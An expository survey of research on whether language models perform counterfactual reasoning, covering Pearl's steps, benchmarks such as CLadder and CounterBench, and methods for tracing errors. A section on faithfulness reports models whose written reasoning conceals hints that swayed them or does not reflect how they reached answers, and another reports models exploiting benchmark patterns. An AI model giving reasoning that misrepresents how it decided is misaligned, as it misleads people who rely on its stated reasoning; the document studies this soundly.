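In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2024), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 familiar tasks with altered rules, such as addition in base 9. There, 27 + 62 = 100, because the numbers are 25 and 56 in base 10 and their sum, 81, is 9 squared. Vashishtha and colleagues point out that the prompt supplies the base, so the only change is do(base = 9). Knowing that 27 + 62 = 89 in base 10 doesn't help. Abduction would be necessary if the question said that somebody added 27 and 62 in an unknown base and got 100, then asked what they would have got for 35 + 44. The solver would have to work out that the base was 9 before arriving at 80.

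Another item from Vashishtha and colleagues has a hidden input that the solver can work out from the other numbers. Ravi orders 6 catering trays at $68 each for an office lunch. He gets 14% off the trays and pays an unstated service fee per tray, for a total of $353.88. What would 11 trays have cost? The discounted trays come to $350.88, so the fee is $0.50 per tray and 11 trays would have cost $648.78. The second version states the fee, so the solver can ignore the $353.88.

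The first version passes the test because nobody can answer it without the total. But every part of the bill is proportional to the number of trays, so a solver can also get the correct answer, $648.78, by multiplying $353.88 by 11/6, without finding the fee. The test therefore identifies questions that need the observation, but a correct answer does not prove that the solver inferred the hidden variable explicitly.

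*A student with a fully stated background.* Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, describe a student from a low-income family who had no tutoring, studied 5 hours a week and scored 78. With tutoring, their equations give 9 hours of study and a score of 85. The calculation uses the family's income and the new value for tutoring, but never the 78. (The income is a stated input to the equations, so it has to stay when a tester deletes the observed result.)

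The student's score of 78 would matter if students differed in ways the equations left out. Suppose each student had a fixed personal bonus or penalty, and the equations predicted 74 for such a student without tutoring. This student's bonus would be 4 points, and their score with tutoring would have been 89. Yang and colleagues list inferring hidden variables among Pearl's steps, but the four tasks they set language models do not include it. The tasks are to identify the variables, draw the causal graph, identify the change and work out the outcome.

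To answer "In which country would the Eiffel Tower stand if it were in Rome?", a language model has to recall that Rome is in Italy. This recall isn't abduction in Pearl's sense, because the model doesn't infer the fact from an observation about the case. A question such as "Why did Einstein refuse the Nobel Prize?" contains a false presupposition but no hypothetical change, and the right response is to correct the presupposition.

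A counterfactual's premise need not be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example that if Jones had taken arsenic, his symptoms would have been just what they are. A doctor might say this to argue that Jones did take arsenic.

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses an open historical question: "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" The prompt reports no observation, so the evidence for abduction is the actual past, which the language model must draw from its stored knowledge. How fast people took up smartphones shows how much they wanted internet access on the move, and that demand affects what they would have used instead. All three conditions therefore hold. By contrast, a what-if about how known physical laws would play out in new circumstances may need no information about the past.

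### Sorting the benchmarks

Six sets of questions appear often in this literature, including Wu's altered tasks. CRASS (Frohberg and Binder, 2022) turns everyday conditionals into questions with fixed answers. IfQA (Yu and colleagues, 2023) asks factual questions under imagined premises. CLadder (Jin and colleagues, 2023) contains formal questions from all three rungs of the ladder of causation.

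CounterBench, by Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), has 1,200 yes-or-no questions about made-up causes with nonsense names. WhatIfBench, which contains the smartphone example, has 220 open-ended questions and draws on sources such as the site *xkcd What If* and an alternate-history forum.

| Benchmark | Does it need abduction? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CRASS | Rarely | The usual consequence of the premise is enough |
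| IfQA | Rarely | The solver combines the premise with known facts |
| Wu's altered tasks | No | The prompt gives the new rule and all the inputs |
| CLadder | For some rung 3 questions | The observation may be evidence about an unstated cause |
| CounterBench | Almost never | The prompt gives the rules and the observed causes |
| WhatIfBench | For many historical and social questions | The actual past is evidence about hidden conditions |

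The classification of CRASS depends mainly on the third condition. If somebody drops a glass and it breaks, it would not have broken had they held on to it, no matter how thick the glass or how hard the floor.

CounterBench is harder to classify, because its developers present it as a test of Pearl's counterfactuals and their own prompting method has an abduction phase. In a typical question, X and V1 together cause V2, a chain of further causes leads from V2 to Y, and the question asks whether Y would occur without X. One of the five question types adds an observation, but the observation is only that V1 happened. Because the questions already give the rules and conditions, the abduction phase can do little except collect them.

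The type with "backdoor" paths comes closest to needing an inference. In its template, V1 causes X, and X and V1 together cause V2. Suppose V1 is the only cause of X and we learn that X did not happen. Then V1 did not happen either, and forcing X to happen would still not produce V2. Someone who doesn't infer that V1 was absent could wrongly conclude that V2 would happen. But if the question removes X instead, V2 does not happen whether or not V1 did, so no inference is needed.

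Many WhatIfBench questions require abduction, but the benchmark doesn't score it separately. Its graders check whether the text supports each causal link in an answer, and whether the answer respects the premise, covers the main mechanisms and handles uncertainty. An answer could do well on all of these while relying on a general account of technology and ignoring the evidence from how smartphones actually spread.

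### How much of this is a dispute about words

Under Pearl's formal definition, a question can be counterfactual even when nothing is hidden. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* restates this definition, under which "Y would be y in situation u, had X been x" means that Y_x(u) = y. The definition takes u as given and does not specify how it became known. Chen and colleagues define their basic question type this way, so they can correctly call it counterfactual.

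When u is known, the counterfactual and interventional formulas give the same number, so either label is correct. But a test that always states u measures only intervention and prediction, even if it is labeled counterfactual. Measuring abduction requires a test that leaves at least part of u for the model to infer.

The wider usage persists. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines counterfactual causality by whether an observed outcome would have been different if a past action had been different. Questions that fit this definition can require abduction, but the survey appears to cite IfQA for its representative task, and IfQA questions rarely require it.

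### Hypotheticals and counterfactuals in psychology

Psychologists draw the distinction slightly differently, using "hypothetical" for a possible future and "counterfactual" for an alternative present. In *What would have happened?*, Gerstenberg (2022) showed people clips in which billiard balls A and B collide near a gate. Some people judged whether B *would go* through the gate if A weren't there, and others whether B *would have gone* through had A not been there. A block in front of the gate sometimes moved, so the two judgements could differ. People's views on whether A *caused* B to go through the gate matched the counterfactual judgements and not the hypothetical ones.

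Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *That was close!*, found the same for decisions. A player on a grid has ten time steps to reach a star by a red or a blue path, while doors on the paths open and close at random. In one trial the player takes the red path and loses because its door never opens, while the blue door opens after the sixth step. People who judged the player's chances in advance were unsure, but those who had seen the whole trial thought the player would probably have won on the blue path.

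The two kinds of judgement needed different computer models. The hypothetical model samples the door changes again, while the counterfactual model keeps the ones that actually occurred.

Vashishtha and colleagues cite Gerstenberg when they equate hypotheticals with interventions. But the people in the door experiment watched both doors, so they had nothing to abduce about them. They only had to remember what the doors did and keep it the same in the imagined trial. By the criterion of Vashishtha and colleagues, this question counts as interventional, yet psychologists treat it as a central example of a counterfactual. Keeping chance events fixed is a separate skill from abduction, and a reasoner can fail at it even after seeing the events.

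*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) applies the same requirement to world models, AI systems that simulate how an environment responds to actions. Even plausible simulations of two different actions form a counterfactual comparison only if they share the same hidden background. Without a reliable estimate of that background, a supposed counterfactual is "only conditional generation with causal language attached".

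### Closest worlds

David Lewis's 1973 account of counterfactuals, the main philosophical rival to Pearl's, uses no equations or hidden variables. Lewis proposed that a counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in the closest possible worlds where its premise holds, with closeness meaning overall similarity to the actual world. This defines when a counterfactual is true, given everything about the world, but not how someone with partial knowledge should work out the answer, so it does not include abduction.

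Similarity proved hard to define. In 1975, Kit Fine objected to Lewis's proposal with the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war." A world in which Nixon presses the button but a short circuit stops the missiles is far more like ours than a world after a nuclear war, so the proposal makes the sentence false. Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking the criteria for similarity. The most important is avoiding large violations of natural law, then matching actual history exactly over as much of space and time as possible, then avoiding small violations. Rough similarity in particular facts counts for little or nothing.

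Lewis's similarity ranking has trouble with chance events such as coin tosses. Suppose someone declines to bet on heads, and the coin lands heads. Most people would agree that this person would have won by betting. But the coin lands after the imagined world has departed from ours, and Lewis's ranking gives little weight to matching particular facts after that point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Lewis admitted he did not know what to make of such cases. In an SCM the coin keeps its actual value, as it did for the player who guessed heads and lost.

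Pearl's account also has gaps. The do-operator sets variables to definite values, but a premise such as "if Spain had fought for the Allies or the Axis" does not determine which value to set.

### Changing the past to fit the premise

Lewis and Pearl both keep the past fixed and change something at the point where the counterfactual begins. Lewis allows a law to be broken there, and Pearl replaces an equation. In a deterministic world the only alternative is backtracking, which keeps the laws and changes the past. *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, by Julius von Kügelgen, Abdirisak Mohamed and Sander Beckers, formally defines backtracking within SCMs.

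In their example, Y would equal 3 if X had been 2, but also if the hidden number in Y's equation had been 2 instead, or if both had been 1.5. There are infinitely many other combinations. These three possibilities make Z equal to 4, 3 and 3.5. To choose among the combinations, the definition adds a probability distribution over imagined hidden values given the actual ones. This distribution usually favours small changes. If changes to X and to the hidden number are equally likely, the most probable answer is 3.5.

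On this reading, the test for abduction no longer applies as it stands. Here the observation fixes every hidden variable in the actual case, but the reasoner still has to work backwards to find their values in the imagined one. Some premises also become impossible, such as supposing that X and Y differ when the equations make Y a copy of X.

In 2015 Lucas and Kemp proposed a model of human judgements in which each hidden variable keeps its actual value with probability s and otherwise takes a newly drawn one. For the patient who took the drug and recovered, s = 1 gives the counterfactual answer of 0.444 and s = 0 gives the interventional answer of 0.40. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) likewise treats backtracking as a choice, which a reasoner makes by deciding which variables to hold fixed.

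The reading people adopt depends on the question. Von Kügelgen and his co-authors cite a 2013 experiment by Gerstenberg and others in which people were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined change. When asked about its effects, most people did not backtrack. Most benchmark questions are about effects, so Pearl's reading is the natural one for them.

Historical counterfactuals are less clear-cut. The philosopher Julian Reiss argues that they backtrack, because historians look for a likely route to the imagined event instead of a miracle. Someone who imagines that smartphones never spread, for example, has to decide why. Perhaps batteries stayed poor, or governments restricted the phones. These two pasts lead to different futures, so a grader who accepts only one future is testing whether the language model picked the same past as the grader.

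## How a wrong answer is traced to a step

In another version of the catering bill, the delivery fee is flat instead of per tray, and the prompt does not state it. Trays cost $68 each, and Ravi gets 14% off the trays. Six trays cost $353.88 in total, and the question is what eleven would have cost. The six discounted trays come to $350.88, so the fee is $3. Eleven discounted trays come to $643.28, so the bill would have been $646.28 with the fee.

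Suppose a language model answers $643.28, which leaves out the fee. The answer alone does not show whether the model failed to infer the fee, which is an error in abduction, or inferred it but did not add it, which is an error in prediction. To find out which, researchers can state the fee and see whether the answer improves, supply the correct result of every earlier stage, work backwards from the wrong number, or read the reasoning trace.

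### Stating the hidden variable

Vashishtha and colleagues write each problem twice, once with a variable hidden and once with its value stated, so a lower score on the hidden version should reflect the added difficulty of abduction.

A smaller drop in accuracy doesn't mean a model is better at abduction, because a model that solves few problems to begin with can't drop far. On the word problems, GPT-4o scored 93.1% with the hidden variable stated and 68.6% without it, a drop of 24.5 points. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a far smaller model, dropped only 9.4 points, from 18.4% to 9.0%.

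Dividing the two scores gives a fairer comparison. Suppose a model, after inferring the hidden variable, does the remaining steps as well as it would with the value stated. Its score on the hidden version is then its success rate at abduction multiplied by its score on the stated version. This gives an abduction success rate of 68.6 / 93.1, or 74%, for GPT-4o and 49% for the small model.

The division assumes that the two versions differ only in abduction, but they often differ in other ways too. In the earlier example, the program returned 4 for x = 20, so r could be 2, 5 or 8. To find every possible output for x = 10, a solver has to trace the program three times, but only once if r is stated. Part of the drop therefore comes from extra prediction work. Exact match adds to this effect because it gives credit only for the complete set of possible outputs. A third version that listed 2, 5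 and 8 as the possible values of r and asked for every possible output would separate the effect of abduction from that of the extra prediction.

Shortcuts bias the comparison in the opposite direction. If a solver can reach the right answer without inferring the hidden variable, the hidden version is easier than it should be and the drop is too small.

The pair also doesn't separate intervention from prediction, because both versions require both steps. A tester can separate them to some extent by stating r and asking for the output with the original x, then for the output with the new one. A model that succeeds on the original x and fails on the new one probably has trouble with the intervention, provided the arithmetic is about equally hard. All these comparisons need known correct answers. *Better Think Thrice* tries to avoid that requirement with a check called double counterfactual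 consistency.

### Supplying the correct result of every earlier stage

Yang and colleagues carried out the most extensive study of this kind, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They divided a counterfactual question into four stages and tested each one separately. The prompt for each stage contained the correct results of the earlier stages, so an early mistake could not affect a later score.

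The study used about 48,600 items from 11 existing datasets, including CRASS and Wu's arithmetic in unusual number bases. Others contain logical arguments, sentences in altered word order, questions about images, students' mathematical misconceptions, and computer code. The seven models tested were GPT-5, o4-mini, Qwen3-VL, two versions of Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-VL. Newer models have since overtaken all of them.

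Yang and colleagues identified four kinds of variable in each item. The exposure is whatever the question changes, and the outcome is the result. A covariate is a background condition that may influence both. A mediator lies on the path from the exposure to the outcome. In one CRASS item, a woman opens a treasure chest, and the question is what would have happened if she had not. The exposure is opening the chest, the covariates are having a key and being physically able to open the chest, the mediator is the release of the lock, and the outcome is an open chest. In the counterfactual case, the lock stays shut and the chest stays closed.

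The language model's tasks were to:

1. find the variables in the description;
2. draw the causal graph, given the variables;
3. spot the change, meaning the new value of the exposure;
4. infer the new mediator and the new outcome.

Spotting the change was scored by accuracy and the other stages by F1, which gives partial credit when an answer is a set. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of listed items that are correct and the share of correct items that the model listed. If the correct items are the key and physical ability and the model lists only the key, these shares are 1 and ½, so its F1 is 0.67.

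The graphs mostly scored above 0.9. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how closely the task follows a rule, and their examples support this explanation. The prompt labels each variable with its role, and the arrows always follow the same pattern: from each covariate to the other three kinds of variable, from the exposure to the mediator and the outcome, and from the mediator to the outcome. In the treasure chest example, this gives nine arrows, and the intervention removes the two that point to the exposure. A language model that knows the pattern can draw these graphs without knowing anything about chests, so a high score is weak evidence that it could work out the causes in an unfamiliar situation.

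The models were also good at spotting the change, which the question usually states outright. They did worse on variables that the text leaves unstated. These are the F1 scores, out of 100, of four of the models on CRASS, the easiest dataset:

| What the model had to find | GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL | Llama 4 Scout | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exposure | 92.3 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 88.6 |
| The mediator | 87.4 | 72.8 | 81.2 | 74.1 |
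| The mediator after the change | 92.1 | 80.5 | 70.1 | 81.7 |
| The outcome after the change | 88.0 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 75.2 |

Code was much harder. On Open-Critic, a set of code-generation items, scores for the new outcome ranged from 39.2 for Llama 4 Scout to 69.4 for GPT-5. On every dataset, every model scored lower for the new outcome than for the new mediator, as one would expect if errors build up along the causal path.

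Llama 4 Scout beat Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5 Pro at finding the original mediator on all 11 datasets, yet it had the lowest score of all seven models for the new outcome. Testing the stages separately showed that it was strong at reading a situation but weak at working out consequences, which a single end-to-end score would have hidden.

Yang and colleagues then tested their diagnosis by helping the models at different stages. For the stated variables, they gave the models tools that pick out names in text, objects in images, and structures in code. For the unstated variables, they used prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning or several attempts. Depending on the model and dataset, help with the stated variables raised the final outcome score by 1.2 to 4.2 points, help with the unstated ones raised it by 3.3 to 11.2 points, and both together raised it by 5.3 to 14.2 points. These results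 support the conclusion that unstated variables were the main bottleneck.

Some of the difficulty with unstated variables may come from the marking, because a model can score low on a mediator when its answer is reasonable but differs from the annotator's. In one item, a person runs a marathon and collapses, and the expected mediator is "dehydration". Models prompted to explore several branching lines of thought answered "overexertion" or "lack of training". Yang and colleagues treat these answers as overthinking, but a person could reasonably give either. Another item concerns ordinary English word order, subject-verb-object, and its expected mediator is a "reordering operation" into subject-object-verb. For the version with altered word order, the expected mediator is an operation that restores the ordinary order. The two labels look swapped, so a model that reasoned correctly could lose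 points.

#### What supplied results leave out

As with the tutored student, none of the four stages tests abduction, because the covariates are given and the equations contain no other background influence. A mediator is unstated, but it is not a hidden variable in the SCM sense, because the reasoner can work it out from the exposure using the SCM's equations and does not need to infer it from the outcome. Finding the variables and drawing the graph build the SCM, spotting the change is part of intervention, and inferring the outcome is prediction. A language model could therefore score perfectly on all four stages and still be unable to work out Ravi's delivery fee.

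More generally, supplying correct earlier results removes the errors that a model would normally carry forward. In *ASCENT* (2026), a benchmark of medical diagnosis, o3-mini's F1 at the third step was 0.82 when it received the correct diagnostic impression from the previous step and 0.03 when it received its own. The model formed a wrong impression at some step in 275 of the 305 cases and recovered in none of them. Scores for separate steps therefore cannot predict how often a model will complete the whole sequence correctly.

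The method also assumes that a language model uses the information in its prompt well. *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), a benchmark of university-level problems, offers some support. Models improved more when given the correct answers to intermediate questions than when given the questions alone, so they used intermediate results better than they derived them. But supplied results can also make a later stage easier. On all 11 datasets, GPT-5 scored higher on the mediator after the change than on the original mediator, probably because the prompt for the later stage included the original one. For example, someone who knows that a lock was released can easily guess that it would have stayed shut without the woman's action.

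### Working backwards from the wrong number

Teachers often diagnose mistakes from the answer alone. In 1978, Brown and Burton's BUGGY project modelled children's arithmetic errors as small changes to a correct procedure, so that a wrong answer could be traced to a specific faulty rule. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) turns 101 such rules into computer programs. One rule adds two fractions by adding their numerators and adding their denominators, so ½ + ⅓ becomes ⅖.

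The same approach works for the catering bill. The table shows the answer each method would produce for eleven trays, first with a flat $3 delivery fee and then with the published version's fee of $0.50 per tray.

| What the solver does | Flat fee | Fee per tray |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the fee and applies it correctly | **$646.28** | **$648.78** |
| Leaves out the fee | $643.28 | $643.28 |
| Repeats the bill for six trays | $353.88 | $353.88 |
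| Infers the fee, then takes 14% off it | $645.86 | $648.01 |
| Multiplies the whole bill by 11/6 | $648.78 | **$648.78** |

With a flat fee, each mistake leads to a different number. A solver that answers $643.28 probably never inferred the fee, and one that answers $353.88 probably never changed the order from six trays to eleven. An answer of $645.86 means the solver applied the discount to the fee as well as the trays, which is a prediction error. An answer of $648.78 means the solver scaled the whole bill with the number of trays, as if the delivery fee rose too.

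These readings are guesses. A solver that infers the fee and then drops it also answers $643.28. Asking the question again with the fee stated can help tell the two errors apart. If the answer becomes $646.28, the solver can use a fee it knows, so abduction was probably the problem. If the answer stays at $643.28, the solver is dropping a fee it has been told about. An answer of $648.78 could also have two causes, plain scaling or misreading a flat fee as a fee per tray.

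Mistakes can also cancel out. Suppose a solver wrongly assumes throughout that the 14% discount covers the delivery fee. The fee before the discount then comes out at about $3.49 instead of $3. Taking 14% off in the new bill brings it back to $3, and the final answer is the correct $646.28. The answer $645.86 appears only if the solver applies the discount to the fee in only one half of the calculation.

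In the version published by Vashishtha and colleagues, scaling gives the correct answer, $648.78, so a tester cannot tell from that answer whether the solver inferred the fee. The flat-fee answer, $646.28, is wrong in this version. It suggests that the solver found the $3 in total fees but kept that total fixed, although it depends on the number of trays.

The researchers checked that the hidden variable mattered by varying its value and regenerating any problem whose final answer did not change. The catering problem passes this check because a higher fee makes eleven trays more expensive. But it makes six trays more expensive in the same proportion, so scaling works whatever the fee is. Their other word problems include flat charges, for which scaling fails, and unknown numbers of extra items. A tester who wants to rule out scaling therefore has to check whether it works on each problem.

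Even the flat-fee version can be solved without finding the fee. Five more discounted trays cost $292.40, and adding this to the observed total of $353.88 gives $646.28. This method is sound because it starts from the observed total and assumes that the fee stays the same, but it doesn't show whether the solver inferred the fee.

Working backwards from a wrong answer is most reliable when solvers make systematic errors and the tester chooses numbers so that each error gives a different answer. It is also hard to automate. Chen, Liu and Sonkar showed nine language models a single wrong answer from a student and asked them to predict the same student's answer to a differently worded problem. The models solved 66% of the problems themselves but predicted only 40% of the students' wrong answers. Predictions improved by 3 to 15 points when the models could also see the student's working.

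### Reading the reasoning trace

A language model's reasoning trace takes the place of the student's working. If it contains the line "the delivery fee must be $3", followed by a total without the fee, the error appears to be in prediction. Reading thousands of traces by hand takes too long, so researchers usually have another language model judge them.

Vashishtha and colleagues used o4-mini as a judge to trace errors. They gave it the question, the correct answers and a model's response, and it rated the response from 1 to 5 on planning, meaning whether it followed abduction, intervention and prediction in order, and on execution, meaning whether it calculated correctly. Larger general-purpose models got higher ratings for execution but not for planning, which is relevant to how they fail at abduction.

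The planning rubric can penalise a clumsy but valid method. It gives the top rating to a solver who works backwards from the original output to the hidden value, usually with an equation. A solver who starts by trying every possible value without using the observed output gets the lowest rating, and one who gives up on working backwards and turns to enumeration gets 3. But enumeration, the method behind the earlier table for r, is a correct way to do abduction and may be the simplest for a program with a modulo. The judge also has the correct answers, which might make it rate the plan behind a correct answer more generously.

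Labels for types of error can overlap too. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), a fixed judge, Claude Sonnet 5, checks answers to mathematical problems for several kinds of failure and must quote evidence for each. The label "compositional collapse" covers a model that mentions a requirement and then drops or misapplies it. "Reasoning drift" covers a trace that starts correctly and goes wrong at a later step. A solver who finds the $3 fee and forgets to add it fits both labels. The count of each type of error therefore depends on the rule for choosing between them, even if everyone agrees that the final answer is wrong.

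### Whether the trace reflects how the model got its answer

A judge can only read what the language model wrote, and the model may have arrived at its answer in some other way. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this problem with a causal graph. If the trace is faithful, the prompt influences the answer through the trace. If it is unfaithful, the prompt also influences the answer directly. The paper distinguishes a trace that contains enough information to determine the answer from one that the model uses. A trace that derives the $3 fee and then $646.28 contains enough information, but the model might have written the same number without it.

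One way to test faithfulness is to add a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the hint changes a model's answer, a faithful trace should mention it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged such hints only 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows how much such figures depend on how the traces are classified. He used three methods to classify 10,276 traces in which 12 models had switched their answers to match a hint. A search for key phrases found that 74.4% acknowledged the hint. The search combined with a panel of language models found 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 alone found 69.7%.

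Most of the disagreement was about whether mentioning a hint counts as relying on it. For hints that appeal to the opinion of the user or an authority, the panel counted 97.3% of traces as faithful and Sonnet counted 53.9%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the panel's judgements and seventh by Sonnet's. The same ambiguity affects judgements about abduction, since a trace can mention a hidden fee without using it in the calculation.

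Researchers can also examine a network's internal activity instead of relying on the text it writes. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read this activity, to predict the final answer while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B were still reasoning. They compared the probes with a language model that read only the trace so far. On MMLU, whose questions mostly test recall, the probes could predict the answer long before the trace revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the two improved at more similar rates. The average difference between those rates was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS, whose trace therefore lagged behind the probes even on hard questions.

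Another approach is to alter the reasoning trace and see whether the answer changes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B on GSM8K, which contains school word problems like the catering bill, only 3.9% of continuations followed the altered step to a wrong answer. On BIG-Bench Hard, which contains harder reasoning tasks, 40.9% did. Both results fit Boppana and colleagues' finding that models depend more on what they write when the problem is hard for them.

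Jia and Mu classified almost all of the remaining GSM8K continuations as silently ignoring the error, and very few as openly correcting it. That split is much less certain, because the share of non-propagating continuations counted as silent across all three datasets ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on the judge's instructions.

These findings also affect tests that give a language model the correct results of earlier steps, because a model that can ignore a wrong number in its own reasoning may also ignore a correct one in the prompt. On easy word problems, a faulty line in the trace may not have affected the final answer.

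Editing the text can also exaggerate how much a model relies on it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave small Qwen3 models lookup puzzles with invented names, in which each answer is the starting point for the next step. At the point where a model wrote an intermediate name, they replaced its internal activity with activity from a run in which that name was different. If the model was using the written step, its final answer should switch to the one the new name implies.

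In Qwen3-4B, the answer switched 76.9% of the time. Editing the written name instead switched it 88.2% of the time. The gap was widest, at about 20 points, on the easiest puzzles. So the result of a test that edits the text is better treated as an upper limit.

In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the share that switched with the internal change fell from 68.4% on two-step puzzles to 29.7% on six-step puzzles. This appears to conflict with Jia and Mu's finding that models rely more on the trace as tasks get harder. The two experiments use different models, tasks and definitions of difficulty, so the relationship may depend on what makes a task hard. Neither experiment includes questions that require inferring a hidden variable.

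#### Finding the step that mattered

Even when a model uses its trace, a judge may not be able to tell which step was decisive. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured each step's importance by restarting the model from that point 50 times and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps began by suggesting that there might be a mistake. One made no difference, while the other uncovered a sign error and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

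Only about 2% of steps changed the probability by more than 10 points. The best untrained judge was far from reliable at identifying these steps. It scored a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed on one set of problems, and a sixth on another. Judges trained for the task reached about half of the maximum when the final answer was wrong, and 10 to 20% when it was right.

This is encouraging for diagnosis, which mainly concerns wrong answers, but Du and colleagues suggest that part of the difference arises because the decisive step in a wrong response is often the line that states the final answer, which is easy to spot. Flagging that line does not show whether the error came from abduction, intervention or prediction.

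A logically essential step can also score zero for importance. If a model would work out the $3 fee every time it restarted, the line where it does so would not change the probability of the final answer. The measure shows where a particular model's answer was uncertain, which may not be where the problem requires an inference.

*HPFA* (2026) combines restarting with correction. It defines the root cause of a wrong answer as the earliest step whose replacement can correct the answer when the model redoes everything after it. For the answer of $643.28, a researcher could replace the line "no other charges apply" with "the delivery fee is $3" and let the model continue. If the model then reaches $646.28, the missing inference was probably the cause, though the doubts about editing text still apply.

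The rule can still identify a correct step as the root cause. Suppose the trace opens by correctly listing the price and the discount. Replacing that line with "first subtract the cost of the trays from the total to find the fee" might also correct the answer. The definition would then make the opening line the root cause because it comes before the model's mistake, which was to assume that there were no other charges.

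## Where the causal model comes from: the prompt or the language model's own knowledge

Abduction, intervention and prediction all require a causal model. The prompt about the catering bill supplies most of one. For the question about the headache and the aspirin, the language model has to build the whole causal model from its stored knowledge, and if it builds the wrong one, its answer can be wrong even when it carries out all three steps correctly.

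### Causal models described in words

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, tests the easier case, where the prompt describes the causal model. A program picks a causal graph and a set of probabilities, turns them into a short story with a yes-or-no question, and computes the answer from the same SCM. The ten question types cover all three rungs. Some stories use nonsense words or causal links that contradict common sense, so that the language model can't rely on stored knowledge.

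Jin and colleagues also wrote CausalCoT, a prompt with instructions to extract the graph, classify the question, write it as a formula, collect the numbers in the text, derive an expression that uses only those numbers, and calculate. GPT-4 scored higher with this prompt than without it. It made few mistakes in reading the graph or in the final arithmetic, and many more in classifying the question and deriving the expression. The prompt's stages do not match Pearl's three steps, because extracting the graph comes before all three and no stage is devoted to abduction.

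Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions with the CLadder program and used them to test models from several years. Guessing would score about 50%. "With reasoning" means the model worked through the problem at a medium effort setting before answering. The last column covers questions asking what would have happened to one individual under fixed rules, which CLadder calls deterministic counterfactuals.

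| Solver | All questions (%) | Deterministic counterfactuals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4 | 71.0 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 91.7 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Random forest on surface features | 86.8 | 48.6 |

The random forest in the last row is a simple classifier that combines many decision trees. Clarke and colleagues trained it on features such as the length of the question, the first two probabilities and the presence of words like "increase". It is given no causal graph, yet it beats GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning, because the CLadder program leaves patterns in its questions. For one question type, the correct answer depends only on whether the question asks if X affects Y or if X does *not* affect Y. For many questions about average treatment effects, comparing the first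 two numbers in the text is enough.

Clarke and colleagues then removed parts of the questions. Deleting the background and the description of the graph lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Deleting some or all of the probabilities should have made the answers impossible to calculate, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On one question, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong when they removed "hard" from "hard-working". They conclude that the models have most likely learned CLadder's patterns from the many public copies of its data.

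A small drop in score after deleting the graph may show only that many questions do not need the graph. Clarke and colleagues also tested four models that had probably never seen CLadder. These scored between 52% and 64% overall, but between 80% and 97% on average treatment effects. Evidently, a model can guess the answer to these questions by comparing the two numbers given, even if it has never seen the benchmark.

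The deterministic counterfactuals are the type closest to the three-step procedure, and on these the random forest does no better than chance. The surface features that Clarke and colleagues tried cannot explain the 93% that GPT-5.6 Sol reaches with reasoning. Subtler patterns might explain it, and nobody outside the companies can check the training data.

The same models do badly on CounterBench. All the GPT models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest scored 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign that skill on CLadder does not carry over. But it is odd for a model to answer 93% of one set of rule-based counterfactuals correctly and score near chance on another. CounterBench's answer key may depend on an interpretation of the rules that careful solvers do not share, and the random forest's success suggests that the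 key follows the wording closely. Until someone checks the disputed items by hand, the low scores are weaker evidence of trouble with intervention or prediction than they seem.

#### Correct formulas that graders reject

Scoring the intermediate stages is hard for a different reason: one causal quantity can have many correct formulas. Pearl's do-calculus has three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(·) without changing their value, and each rule applies only if the graph satisfies a certain condition. Suppose that, in some graph, A and C have no effect on F, and D tells us nothing more about F once we set B. Then P(F | do(A), do(B), do(C), D) equals P(F | do(B)), but if the reference answer is the second formula, a grader that compares only the text marks the first one wrong.

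He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, built a program that searches for a chain of valid rewriting steps between a model's formula and the reference formula. On CLadder questions, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 58% under text comparison to 94% under this check, and Llama 3.1-8B's rose from 57% to 73%. Two models that already wrote formulas in the expected style gained only 2 and 4 points. GPT-4o did not work well as a grader. For those two models, it was stricter than plain text comparison and rejected many formulas that matched the reference exactly.

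All four models are small and old, and the final yes-or-no scores in the table above do not depend on how formulas are graded. The result matters for diagnosis, because a researcher who grades the formula stage of a prompt like CausalCoT by comparing text could blame that stage for errors the model never made. The check handles only formulas that describe a single world, so it cannot compare rung 3 formulas that mention both the actual world and the imagined one.

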